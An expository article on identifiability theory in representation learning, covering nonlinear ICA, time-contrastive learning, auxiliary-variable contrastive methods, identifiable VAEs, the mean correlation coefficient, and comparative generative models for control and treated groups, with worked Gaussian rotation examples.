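# When comparing classes reveals latent concepts: identifiability theory and contrastive learning

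## What it means to recover a latent concept

Identifiability theory studies when data are enough to determine the hidden quantities that produced them. Contrastive learning trains neural networks to tell matched examples from mismatched ones. Identifiability theory is decades older. Statisticians have known since at least the 1950s that the standard model of factor analysis leaves its hidden factors undetermined. In 2016, Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka connected the two subjects by showing that a network trained to guess which segment of a time series a data point comes from can, under certain conditions, recover the hidden signals behind the series. Later theorems replaced time segments with class labels, experimental conditions or pairs of images. Most of them rely on the observation that hidden concepts vary from one group of data to the next, and that this variation provides information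 a single undivided dataset lacks.

### Sharks, turtles and the basic terms

Consider photographs of sea animals in two folders, sharks and turtles. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, set up their theory with this picture. Behind each photograph stand a handful of facts that no one has written down: whether the animal has a shell, how sleek its body is, how the light falls. A *latent concept* is an unobserved variable of this kind. Collect the concepts of one photograph in a vector $z$ and its pixels in a longer vector $x$. The *generator* is the unknown function $f$ that turns concepts into pixels:

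$$x = f(z).$$

Zheng and colleagues require only that $f$ be smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. Invertible means that two different settings of the concepts never give the same photograph. This requirement is stronger than it looks. A photograph of a turtle whose shell is entirely hidden behind a rock violates it, because a different shell could give the same photograph.

The label on the folder is the *class*, $c$, which can be any observed label that groups examples, such as a category, a time segment or an experimental condition. Some concepts, such as shell and sleek body, change their distribution with the class, while others, such as lighting, do not. The class-concept matrix, a table of zeros and ones, records which concepts each class affects. Zheng and colleagues also assume that the class-dependent concepts vary independently within a class. In their example, wings and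 feathers are related but become independent once we know the animal is a bird. Much of the theory depends on this assumption, which would clearly be false for wingspan and body weight among birds.

An *encoder* is a trained function $h$ that maps a photograph $x$ to a representation $\hat z = h(x)$. The ideal encoder is the inverse of $f$. We can check for this directly only in a simulation, where we know $z$.

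What one can check is the fit to the data. Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they give the data the same distribution within every class:

$$\hat p(x \mid c) = p(x \mid c) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } c.$$

No sample, however large, separates two such models. A model is *identifiable* if its observationally equivalent versions never disagree about the concepts. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the strict definition for a model with parameters $\theta$:

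$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Longrightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

Their example of a failure is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so it is the same for $\mu = \sigma = 1$ as for $\mu = \sigma = 5$. A billion tosses would give a very precise estimate of the ratio but would not determine $\mu$.

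### Grades of recovery

For concepts the strict definition asks too much. The data cannot show that the shell ought to be concept 1 rather than concept 4, or that its size belongs in centimetres rather than in the logarithm of centimetres. Theorems therefore come with a stated ambiguity, usually one of these:

| Grade | Formula | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise | $\hat z_i = g_i(z_{\pi(i)})$ | the order $\pi$ of the concepts, and an invertible rescaling $g_i$ of each |
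| Block | $\hat z_S = g_S(z_S)$ | how the concepts inside the group $S$ mix with each other (invertibly) |
| Linear | $\hat z = A z$ | the invertible matrix $A$ |

These kinds of recovery differ in their Jacobian, the table of derivatives $\partial \hat z_i / \partial z_j$. With element-wise recovery, each row and column has exactly one non-zero entry, so a change in the shell changes only one recovered coordinate. If shell and sleek body instead form a block, a change in either may change both of the block's coordinates, but a change in the lighting changes neither. With linear recovery, every entry may be non-zero, but the entries are the same for every photograph.

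Element-wise recovery allows each concept to be transformed by its own nonlinear function, so it is not simply a stricter version of linear recovery. Still, one further step is often enough to separate the concepts after linear recovery. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, treat a case where a matrix of this kind remains, and suggest removing it with linear independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method that unmixes a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian signals.

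### Why one unlabelled dataset is not enough

Now tip both folders into one pile and throw the labels away. Suppose that there are just two concepts, and that they are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotate the pair through any angle $\theta$:

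$$z_1' = z_1\cos\theta - z_2\sin\theta, \qquad z_2' = z_1\sin\theta + z_2\cos\theta.$$

The rotation has not changed the distance from the origin, so $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ are again independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. If $R$ is the rotation, we can replace the generator $f$ with $f' = f \circ R^{-1}$, which undoes the rotation and then applies $f$. Then $f'(z') = f(z) = x$ for every photograph. The two models are observationally equivalent, but at 45 degrees each "concept" in the rotated model is an equal blend of shell and sleek body. A second class in which the two concepts have unequal variances can break the symmetry. Factor analysts have long known this ambiguity as the problem of factor rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues note in their review that modern deep generative models tend to start from the same kind of Gaussian latents, and so have the same problem.

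When the generator is linear, only Gaussian latents cause this problem. Independent non-Gaussian latents are identifiable up to order and scale, which is why linear ICA works. When the generator is nonlinear, non-Gaussian latents have the same problem. The usual reference for the nonlinear case is a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen, though Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the construction to Georges Darmois in 1952 and call the 1999 version a slight generalisation.

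The construction is short. Take two observed variables with any smooth joint distribution. Keep $x_1$ as it is, and replace $x_2$ with

$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 < x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1),$$

the percentile of $x_2$ among all cases that share the same $x_1$. Whatever the value of $x_1$, this percentile spreads evenly between 0 and 1. Its distribution does not depend on $x_1$, and that is what independence means. So $x_1$ and $g$ are two independent components that together reproduce the data. With more variables one repeats the step, taking the percentile of each new variable given all the earlier ones.

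By this standard a raw pixel would count as a hidden concept. Worse, the recipe can start from any other smooth combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and give a different pair of independent components. One can then stretch each component separately to give it any distribution, including that of a true concept. The result is a false model with the correct latent and data distributions.

The recipe can give different answers depending on which variable it starts from, even when both answers fit the data perfectly. Let $x_1 = z_1$ and $x_2 = z_1 + z_2$, with the same Gaussian concepts as before. Starting from $x_1$, the recipe happens to recover the true concepts, because the percentile of $x_2$ given $x_1$ depends only on $x_2 - x_1 = z_2$. Starting from $x_2$, it gives $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ after stretching, which is the 45-degree rotation again, up to a sign.

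But the proof requires data points that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Time order and class labels both break this condition. In *Publications*, the annotated list on his website, Hyvärinen describes the solution as highly non-unique "if the data has no temporal structure".

Meanwhile, many machine learning researchers were trying to learn "disentangled" representations, with one coordinate per concept, from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent latents, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the joint distribution but make every new latent depend on every old one, in the sense that every entry of the Jacobian is non-zero almost everywhere. They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven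 image datasets, with six regularisation strengths per method and fifty random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. They found no way to identify the good runs without labels. When they chose settings on one dataset and applied them to another, the result matched or beat a randomly picked model only 59.3% of the time.

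The theorem covers arbitrary generators, and Locatello and colleagues note that real images may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. In their experiments, six well-known methods did not exploit it reliably on the fairly simple datasets that the field uses. Some of the variation in their results may also come from the metrics, since the longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that measures of disentanglement do not always agree with each other.

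### Identifiability, estimation, interpretability

None of the impossibility results depends on the choice of algorithm. Identifiability is about whether the data determine the concepts, and Hyvärinen and colleagues stress in their review that it is a property of the model, not of any method for fitting it. Estimation is about whether a given procedure finds the concepts from a finite sample, and interpretability is about whether a person can recognize a recovered coordinate as "shell". People often confuse these three questions, but a good answer to one doesn't settle the others.

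Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, show how estimation can go wrong in an identifiable model. They derive an error bound, for $N$ samples, on a contrastive method that provably recovers each concept separately with unlimited data. Part of the bound comes from the complexity of the network and shrinks as $N$ grows. Another part comes from what the network cannot express, and more data do not reduce it. A wider network can express more but is also more complex, so the best width depends on the sample size. In their simulation, with two latents and five time segments, recovery improved as the hidden layers grew from 4 to 64 units and then tended to get worse up to 512, with both 5,000 and 10,000 samples. The generator and the latents were equally identifiable at every width. The bound describes a trade-off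 that agrees with the simulation, but its numerical value is probably of little use, because it grows exponentially with the largest output the network can produce and assumes that training finds the best possible fit.

Interpreting latents is a further step after identifying them. Hyvärinen and colleagues call it futile to interpret the latents of a model that is not identifiable, since quite different latents could fit the data equally well. But they also grant that the components a deep network finds are often very hard to interpret, and they suspect that identifiability in the nonlinear case is mainly useful for other purposes. For instance, a single component might serve as a biomarker even if no one understands how the network computes it. Even the best theorem guarantees only something like "coordinate 3, up to rescaling". Someone still has to compare photographs where coordinate 3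 is high with photographs where it is low to name the concept, and there may be no word that fits.

### Three training objectives

Estimation needs an objective, a quantity that training makes as large or as small as possible. *Maximum likelihood within each class* selects the model under which the observed photographs are most probable, given their labels:

$$\max_{\hat p}\; \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \log \hat p(x_i \mid c_i).$$

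If $x$ and $z$ have the same number of dimensions, and the encoder $h$ is the inverse of the fitted generator, each term splits in two:

$$\log \hat p(x \mid c) = \log \hat p_z(h(x) \mid c) + \log\left|\det J_h(x)\right|.$$

The first part is higher when the representations are likely for the class. The second, which contains the determinant of the encoder's Jacobian $J_h$, corrects for how much the encoder stretches or shrinks space. Without it, $h$ could score highly by mapping every photograph to the most likely point. Normalizing flows, which are networks designed to be invertible, make this determinant easy to compute.

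With unlimited data, a model's average log-likelihood falls short of the best possible value by exactly its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true class distributions. This divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they coincide. So if the true distributions are among the candidates, a model maximizes the average log-likelihood exactly when it is observationally equivalent to the true model. Zheng and colleagues can therefore state their theorems for any model that fits the data, and they mention maximum likelihood only as a way to get one. They add in a footnote that comparison between classes is an inspiration for their theory, not a particular estimation method.

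An ordinary classifier goes from photograph to label. It has an encoder $h$ and, for each class $k$, a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$. *Softmax cross-entropy* is the loss

$$L = -\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \log \frac{\exp(w_{c_i}\!\cdot h(x_i) + b_{c_i})}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot h(x_i) + b_k)},$$

where the fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, these probabilities equal the true $p(c \mid x)$ at the minimum. By Bayes' rule, any two classes $k$ and $l$ then satisfy

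$$(w_k - w_l)\cdot h(x) + b_k - b_l = \log\frac{p(x \mid k)}{p(x \mid l)} + \log\frac{p(k)}{p(l)}.$$

The classifier has learned how much more likely each photograph is in the shark class than in the turtle class, but not the distribution of photographs in either class. A perfect classifier therefore may not give an observationally equivalent model, so recovering the concepts requires a separate proof.

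A *contrastive loss* rewards the network for telling matched examples from mismatched ones. In the version that Lyu and Fu analyse, the network receives a data point $x$ together with either its own label $u$ or a randomly drawn one, and has to say which. The ideal output is $\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$, a log ratio of densities once more. *InfoNCE* turns the test into multiple choice. Given an example $x$, the network must pick out its true partner $x^+$ (another crop of the same photograph, say, or another member of the same class) from a line-up with $K$ unrelated examples $x_1^-, \dots, x_K^-$:

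$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{e^{s(x, x^+)}}{e^{s(x, x^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^K e^{s(x, x_j^-)}}, \qquad s(x, x') = \frac{h(x)\cdot h(x')}{\tau}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With four candidates, an encoder that gives them all the same similarity has a loss of $\log 4$, about 1.39. The formula is softmax cross-entropy with candidates in place of classes. Its ideal score $s(x, x')$ is $\log p(x' \mid x) - \log p(x')$ plus a term that depends only on $x$. Applying the same rotation to every encoding leaves all the dot products unchanged, so with this similarity the loss is the same for an encoder that separates the concepts and for a rotated copy of it.

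### The mean correlation coefficient

Experiments in this field commonly report their success as a *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC. One simulates data with known latents, runs the trained encoder on them, and computes the absolute correlation between every true latent and every recovered coordinate. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching problems, then pairs them off one to one so that the total is as high as possible. The MCC is the average over the pairs:

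$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left|\operatorname{corr}\!\left(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|.$$

A score of 1 is perfect, but scores below 1 are hard to interpret. Rotating the two Gaussian concepts by 20 degrees gives an MCC of 0.94, although about 12% of the variance of each recovered coordinate comes from the wrong concept. At 45 degrees, the worst case, the MCC is still 0.71. An encoder that separates the concepts perfectly but returns the cube of each, which element-wise identifiability allows, has an MCC of 0.77 with ordinary (Pearson) correlation, barely above the worst rotation. Rank correlation fixes this problem because it is unaffected by any increasing rescaling. Lyu and Fu instead use mutual information, with the same Hungarian matching. Mutual information is unaffected by any invertible rescaling, but it has to be estimated from samples and its maximum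 is not fixed at 1.

The average can also hide a lost concept, since nine perfect matches and one complete miss give 0.9. If the true concepts are correlated, a coordinate that copies the wrong one still scores well. Computing MCC requires the true latents, so it is possible only in simulations and the few datasets with recorded factors. A high MCC is evidence that one trained encoder found the latents of one data source. It does not establish identifiability, because the result may be due to the network's architecture or a lucky seed. It also does not show whether a person could name any of the coordinates.

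## Time segments as classes: recovery from changing distributions

The percentile recipe works because every data point comes from the same distribution. In many recordings, the distribution changes over time. In a recording of brain activity, for example, one source may be strong for ten seconds and weak for the next ten, while another rises and falls at different times. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) introduced a training method that uses these changes in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*.

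### Predicting the segment

Time-contrastive learning needs only ordinary classifier training. The method divides a multichannel recording into segments, for instance of equal length, and labels every data point with the number $c$ of its segment. It then trains a softmax classifier to predict the label from the data point. After training, it discards the softmax layer (the weights $w_c$ and offsets $b_c$) and keeps the encoder $h$. The predictions themselves aren't useful, since a data point's time already determines its segment. The hope is that the classifier can predict well only if the encoder represents how the segments differ.

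To turn this hope into a theorem, one needs a model of how they differ. Hyvärinen and Morioka assume that the latents $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are independent within each segment, and that each has a density of the form

$$\log p(z_i \mid c) = \lambda_i(c)\, q(z_i) - \log Z(\lambda_i(c)).$$

Here $q$ is a fixed function, $Z$ makes the density integrate to 1, and $\lambda_i(c)$ sets the distribution of latent $i$ in segment $c$. For a Gaussian with mean zero, $q(z) = -z^2/2$ and $\lambda$ is one over the variance. Setting $q(z) = -|z|$ gives a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The generator $f$ must be smooth and invertible, and the encoder must have one output per latent.

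Now write the density of a data point in terms of its latents:

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i(c)\, q(z_i) + \log\left|\det J_{f^{-1}}(x)\right| - \log Z(c).$$

The determinant is the awkward part, because it depends on the unknown generator. But it is the same in every segment, so it disappears when we subtract the equation for segment 1. The trained classifier supplies the same difference of log densities from its own scores, as any ideal softmax classifier does. Setting the two equal gives, for each segment,

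$$\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\lambda_i(c) - \lambda_i(1)\right] q(z_i) = (w_c - w_1)\cdot h(x) + \beta_c,$$

where $\beta_c$ does not depend on $x$. Collect the differences $\lambda_i(c) - \lambda_i(1)$ in a matrix $L$ with one row per segment and one column per latent. If $L$ has rank $n$, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, we can solve the equations for the latents:

$$q(z) = A\,h(x) + d,$$

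with an invertible matrix $A$ and a constant vector $d$.

The result depends mostly on the rank condition. The first row of $L$ is zero, so the recording needs at least $n+1$ segments. The latents must also change differently from one another across segments. If two latents had equal variances in every segment, their columns would be identical and the proof would fail, however many segments there were.

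### What stays unknown

The result recovers the latents only up to the matrix $A$ and the function $q$. Linear ICA can remove $A$, up to order and scale, because the $q(z_i)$ are independent and cannot be Gaussian, since $q$ has an upper limit and a Gaussian variable has none. This typically gives us the square or absolute value of each latent, so we learn how strong a source is at each moment but not its sign.

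In principle, the sign can also be recovered if $q$ is strictly monotonic in $|z|$. Because the generator is invertible, the points $x$ with $z_i = 0$ form a surface that divides the data space in two, and one side can be labelled positive and the other negative. Recovering the sign gives element-wise identifiability for sources such as Gaussians with changing variance. Hyvärinen and Morioka concede that this may be very difficult in practice, and in their simulations they estimate only $q(z_i)$.

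A latent that never changes between segments has a column of zeros in $L$. The method cannot recover that latent, but with a smaller encoder it can still recover the ones that do change. For example, if lighting is the same for sharks and turtles, comparing the two folders gives no information about lighting.

### Simulated signals and brain recordings

Hyvärinen and Morioka simulated 20 Laplace latents in segments of 512 points. They drew each $\lambda_i(c)$ at random between 0 and 1 and mixed the latents with an invertible neural network, whose depth set how nonlinear the mixing was. After training an encoder of the same depth and running linear ICA on its outputs, they correlated the results with $|z_i|$. They report the scores only as curves. Under nonlinear mixing, time-contrastive learning recovered the absolute values reasonably well, and three other methods failed: a linear ICA that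 also uses changing variances, a kernel-based nonlinear ICA, and a denoising autoencoder. The kernel method failed even though Hyvärinen and Morioka kept whichever 20 of its components best matched the true latents.

Deeper mixing made both classification and recovery worse. Adding segments lowered the classifier's accuracy but improved recovery. With more segments, some are bound to have similar distributions, so more mistakes are unavoidable, but each new segment also adds data and a row to $L$. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the encoder has found the latents.

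For real data they used 306-channel magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the magnetic fields of brain activity, from nine volunteers. They trained an encoder with ten outputs on resting sessions only, cut into 12.5-second segments. Then they tested whether a linear classifier on those outputs could identify, in separate sessions, whether a volunteer was hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus or was at rest. Time-contrastive features did consistently better than the alternatives on this task, where chance accuracy is 25%, and encoders with three or four layers did better than a linear one. The experiment shows that the features are useful, but it cannot show that they are the theorem's latents because nobody knows the true sources in a brain.

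Classes can differ strongly in ways unrelated to the concepts of interest. When a single softmax layer had to separate all segments of all sessions, the encoder mainly learned artefacts that differ between sessions. Hyvärinen and Morioka avoided this by giving each session and volunteer a separate softmax layer on top of a shared encoder.

### Two classes and one rotation

The rank condition is easier to see in the rotation example. Take two independent Gaussian latents with mean zero. In class 1 their variances are $(1, 1)$, and in class 2 they are $(1, 4)$. A rotation by 45 degrees changes nothing in class 1. In class 2 both rotated latents have variance $(1+4)/2 = 2.5$, and their covariance is

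$$\operatorname{cov}(z_1', z_2') = \frac{1 - 4}{2} = -1.5,$$

a correlation of $-0.6$. The rotated latents are no longer independent within class 2, so the rotated model breaks an assumption that the true model satisfies. For variances $v_1, v_2$ and an angle $\theta$ the covariance is $\tfrac12(v_1 - v_2)\sin 2\theta$. When the variances differ, this is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation merely swaps the latents or flips their signs.

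Now suppose that class 2 has variances $(4, 4)$ instead. The covariance is zero at every angle, so no amount of data from these two classes can exclude the rotated model. Yet the classes are easier to tell apart. With equal numbers of examples from each class, the best possible classifier is right about 74% of the time, compared with about 66% when class 2 has variances $(1, 4)$. Recovery depends on whether the latents change differently from each other, not on how much the classes differ.

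The log ratios that an ideal classifier learns make the reason visible:

$$(1,4):\;\; \log\frac{p(x\mid 2)}{p(x \mid 1)} = \tfrac38 z_2^2 - \log 2, \qquad (4,4):\;\; \log\frac{p(x\mid 2)}{p(x \mid 1)} = \tfrac38 (z_1^2 + z_2^2) - \log 4.$$

With $(1,4)$, the ratio depends only on $z_2$. With $(4,4)$, it depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged.

But the ratio for $(1,4)$ does not depend on $z_1$. The entries of $L$ here are differences of inverse variances, so class 2 contributes the row $(0, -\tfrac34)$, and one row cannot give rank 2. The covariance calculation excludes rotations, but the theorem covers every smooth remixing and needs a third class when there are two latents. A third class with variances $(4,1)$ would be enough. So would one with variances $(4,4)$, because its row $(-\tfrac34, -\tfrac34)$ is not a multiple of $(0, -\tfrac34)$, even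 though that class would not help if class 1 were the only other class. Variances of $(1,9)$ would not help, because only the second latent's variance changes.

### True pairs against shuffled pairs

Time-contrastive learning requires a particular family of distributions. In their 2019 paper on auxiliary variables, Hyvärinen and colleagues dropped this requirement and allowed much more than segment numbers to play the role of the class. Their *auxiliary variable* $u$ is anything we observe alongside $x$ that affects the latents: the time, the previous data point, a class label, or the sound that goes with an image. The latents must be independent once we know $u$:

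$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^n q_i(z_i, u).$$

As with wings and feathers, they may still be related across the dataset as a whole.

The auxiliary variable $u$ must contain information from outside $x$, so we cannot compute it from $x$ alone. For example, suppose that $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and we take $u = x_1$. Given $u$, the latents satisfy $z_1 = u - z_2$, so they are completely dependent. If computing $u$ from $x$ did work, it would contradict the impossibility theorem for unlabelled data.

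Training uses the contrastive loss whose finite-sample error Lyu and Fu analysed: a network learns to tell true pairs $(x, u)$ from pairs with a shuffled $u$. Its score has the form

$$r(x, u) = \sum_{i=1}^n \psi_i(h_i(x), u).$$

The network learns the functions $\psi_i$ along with the encoder. Each $\psi_i$ depends on only one encoder output, so the score cannot contain interactions between outputs. This restriction forces the encoder to separate the latent components into different outputs.

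### Where the number 2n+1 comes from

The ideal score for this loss is $\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$, and the determinants cancel again. Write $y = h(x)$ for the encoder's output and $z = v(y)$ for the unknown map from that output to the true latents, which exists because the theorem requires $h$ to be invertible. Then

$$\sum_i \psi_i(y_i, u) = \sum_i q_i(v_i(y), u) - \bar q(y),$$

where $\bar q(y)$ is the log density of the latents without regard to $u$. We want to show that each $v_i$ depends on only one coordinate of $y$.

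Differentiate both sides with respect to two different coordinates, $y_j$ and $y_l$. Every term on the left involves a single coordinate, so the left side becomes zero:

$$0 = \sum_{i=1}^n \left[ q_i''(z_i, u)\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_l} + q_i'(z_i, u)\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_j \partial y_l} \right] - \frac{\partial^2 \bar q}{\partial y_j \partial y_l}.$$

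Primes denote derivatives of $q_i$ with respect to the latent. When $y$ is fixed and $u$ varies, only the coefficients $q_i'$ and $q_i''$ change. Each of the $n$ latents contributes two unknowns, a product of derivatives and a mixed second derivative, and the final term is one more. Each value of $u$ therefore gives one linear equation in $2n+1$ unknowns.

So take $2n+1$ values $u_0, \dots, u_{2n}$ and subtract the equation for $u_0$ from the others. The final term drops out, leaving $2n$ equations for $2n$ unknowns with zero on the other side. If the equations are independent, all the unknowns are zero. This is the *assumption of variability*: with

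$$w(z, u) = \left(q_1', \dots, q_n',\; q_1'', \dots, q_n''\right),$$

the $2n$ vectors $w(z, u_j) - w(z, u_0)$ must be linearly independent at every point.

The products $\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_l}$ are all zero for $j \neq l$, so each latent depends on at most one encoder output at any point, and on exactly one because the map is invertible. That output cannot change from one region to another, because the Jacobian would have to become singular somewhere in between. The encoder therefore recovers each latent separately, up to order and an invertible rescaling, with no linear mixture left over.

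Two latents require 5 classes, and twenty require 41. Having enough classes does not by itself satisfy the assumption, because the vectors must also be independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues say this is the one assumption they cannot call weak or natural. Zheng and colleagues later replaced the required number of classes with a condition on which concepts each class affects.

This condition fails, for instance, for the Gaussians of the rotation example. If only the variance changes, then $q_i(z_i, u) = -\lambda_i(u) z_i^2/2$ plus a constant, so $q_i' = -\lambda_i(u) z_i$ and $q_i'' = -\lambda_i(u)$. Both are multiples of $\lambda_i(u)$, so the vectors span at most $n$ dimensions rather than $2n$, however many classes there are. The same problem affects any family with a single function $q$ per latent, as time-contrastive learning assumes. For such cases Hyvärinen and colleagues prove a separate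 theorem, which requires only $n+1$ values of $u$ but leaves a linear mixture of the $q(z_i)$, as time-contrastive learning does. They also remark that Gaussians with changing mean and variance are too simple for the main theorem. This seems to be a slip, because the vectors $(q', q'')$ for $z$ and $z^2$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(2z, 2)$, which are independent, as their formal condition requires.

Hyvärinen and colleagues ran simulations with five latents and a three-layer mixing network. In one, the latents' variances changed smoothly over a two-dimensional grid, with 65,536 data points and the grid position as $u$. In another, the latents changed across time segments, with the number of segments ranging from 10 to 300. The new method performed about as well as time-contrastive learning in both. Recovery worked even though the encoder was not forced to be invertible, which suggests that invertibility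 matters more for the proof than in practice. The simulations confirm that the method works on data of this kind. But the researchers also ran linear ICA on the features, which the main theorem makes unnecessary in the ideal case, so the simulations hardly test whether the linear mixture vanishes.

### The same condition by maximum likelihood

Both methods so far train a classifier without modelling the data distribution. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, reached a similar guarantee with a likelihood-based method. A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses a decoder network as the generator and an encoder that returns a distribution over latents for each data point. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution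 of the latents given the data point. An ordinary VAE gives the latents one fixed distribution, so the rotation problem remains. The *identifiable VAE* lets this distribution depend on $u$.

Its model is $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$, with noise $\varepsilon$ independent of the latents. There may be fewer latents than data dimensions, and each latent has a density built from $k$ functions:

$$\log p(z_i \mid u) = \log Q_i(z_i) + \sum_{j=1}^k \lambda_{ij}(u)\, T_{ij}(z_i) - \log Z_i(u).$$

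A Gaussian with changing variance has $k = 1$ and $T(z) = z^2$. If the mean changes as well, $k = 2$ and the functions are $z$ and $z^2$.

Suppose that two such models are observationally equivalent. The proof first strips off the noise. Adding independent noise multiplies the Fourier transform of a density by a known factor, and if that factor is almost never zero one can divide it out. So the noiseless distributions agree too. Next, write the equality of log densities at $nk+1$ values of $u$ and subtract the first equation from the others. Everything that does not depend on $u$ drops out, including the determinants. If the $nk \times nk$ matrix of differences $\lambda_{ij}(u_m) - \lambda_{ij}(u_0)$ is invertible, then

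$$T(z) = A\,\tilde T(\tilde z) + c,$$

where the tildes mark the second model. This is the algebra of time-contrastive learning again, starting from two equal likelihoods instead of an ideal classifier. The condition on the matrix is identical to the one in the separate theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues, so one requirement on the classes serves both the shuffled-pair classifier and maximum likelihood. For $k = 2$ it asks for $2n+1$ classes, the same number as before.

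Khemakhem and colleagues also show that $A$ can usually be removed. If $k$ is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, the latents are element-wise identifiable. The same holds for $k = 1$ if $T$ both rises and falls, as $z^2$ does. Three suitable classes are therefore enough for the two Gaussian latents of the rotation example. The earlier theorems leave a linear mixture because they prove less than the data allow.

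The important exception is Gaussian latents whose means change while their variances stay fixed. For example, if three classes have unit variances and means $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, each latent's mean shifts in a different class, but this is not enough to separate the latents. After a rotation by 45 degrees, they are still independent with unit variance in every class, and only the means have changed, to $(0,0)$, $(2.1, 2.1)$ and $(-2.1, 2.1)$. Both versions fit the data equally well. If turtles differed from sharks only in the means of some Gaussian concepts, adding more species that differed in the same way would never give more than linear identifiability.

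Khemakhem and colleagues also show that the VAE reaches the right answer with unlimited data if the encoder's family of distributions contains the true one and training finds the global maximum. Neither condition is easy to check. They originally claimed identifiability for discrete data as well, but withdrew the claim in a corrigendum after finding an error in the proof.

In the main simulation, with five latents and 40 segments of 1,000 points each, the identifiable VAE achieved an MCC above 0.95, slightly better than time-contrastive learning. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the latents.

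Khemakhem and colleagues also compared time-contrastive learning with the identifiable VAE on data that were easy to classify. The mean of one observed variable changed so much between segments that this variable alone identified the segment. Time-contrastive learning could therefore classify accurately without unmixing anything, and it failed to recover the latents. The identifiable VAE did not have this problem, because a good likelihood requires fitting the whole distribution. With unlimited data, the classifier would also have to get every log ratio exactly right, but on a finite sample, a classifier that is already almost always correct gains little by doing so.

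### Control and treated

Many scientific datasets have only two classes, such as healthy and diseased tissue or untreated and treated cells. With more than one latent, all the results above require more than two classes. But a biologist may not need to recover each latent separately. It may be enough to separate the factors that vary in all cells from those that the treatment introduces, which requires only block identifiability.

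Lopez, Huetter and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models*, asked when this is possible. The field calls the task contrastive analysis, though it has no connection with contrastive losses. In their model, shared factors $z$ vary in both groups, and treatment factors $t$ vary only among treated cells and equal zero in the controls. All of them are independent standard Gaussians:

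$$\text{control: } x = f(z, 0), \qquad \text{treated: } x = f(z, t).$$

For a general generator, matching the distributions of both groups does not guarantee that a model separates the shared factors from the treatment factor. Take two shared factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and one treatment factor, $t$, and rotate the pair $(z_1, z_2)$ through an angle equal to $t$. In the controls $t = 0$, so the pair is unchanged. Among treated cells the angle varies with $t$, but a rotated standard Gaussian is still a standard Gaussian, so the rotated pair is still independent of $t$. Both groups therefore keep exactly the same distribution, even though the new model computes each cell's "shared" factors partly from its response to treatment.

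Lopez and colleagues then prove that the answer becomes yes if the true and the learned generator are both continuous, invertible on their range and piecewise affine. Piecewise affine functions are made of flat pieces, and neural networks with ReLU units compute such functions. An earlier theorem by Bohdan Kivva and others implies that two models with these properties can differ only by an affine map of the latents. An affine map that preserves a standard Gaussian is a rotation or a reflection. If it also maps the control cells, where $t = 0$, onto themselves, it must map the perpendicular directions onto themselves too, so it cannot mix the shared block with the treatment block. The counterexample falls outside this theorem because its angle changes continuously with $t$, which no piecewise affine function can reproduce exactly.

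This guarantee is surprising for only two groups, and it depends heavily on the word "exactly". A piecewise affine function with enough pieces can approximate the twisted generator arbitrarily closely, so a large network could fit the data almost perfectly with the blocks mixed, and a finite sample might not reveal the mixing. There is also no particular reason to expect a cell to be piecewise affine.

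Gene expression data are counts, so Lopez and colleagues extended the result to two standard kinds of count noise, Poisson and negative binomial. They found counterexamples for binary data, which disprove a conjecture by Khemakhem and colleagues.

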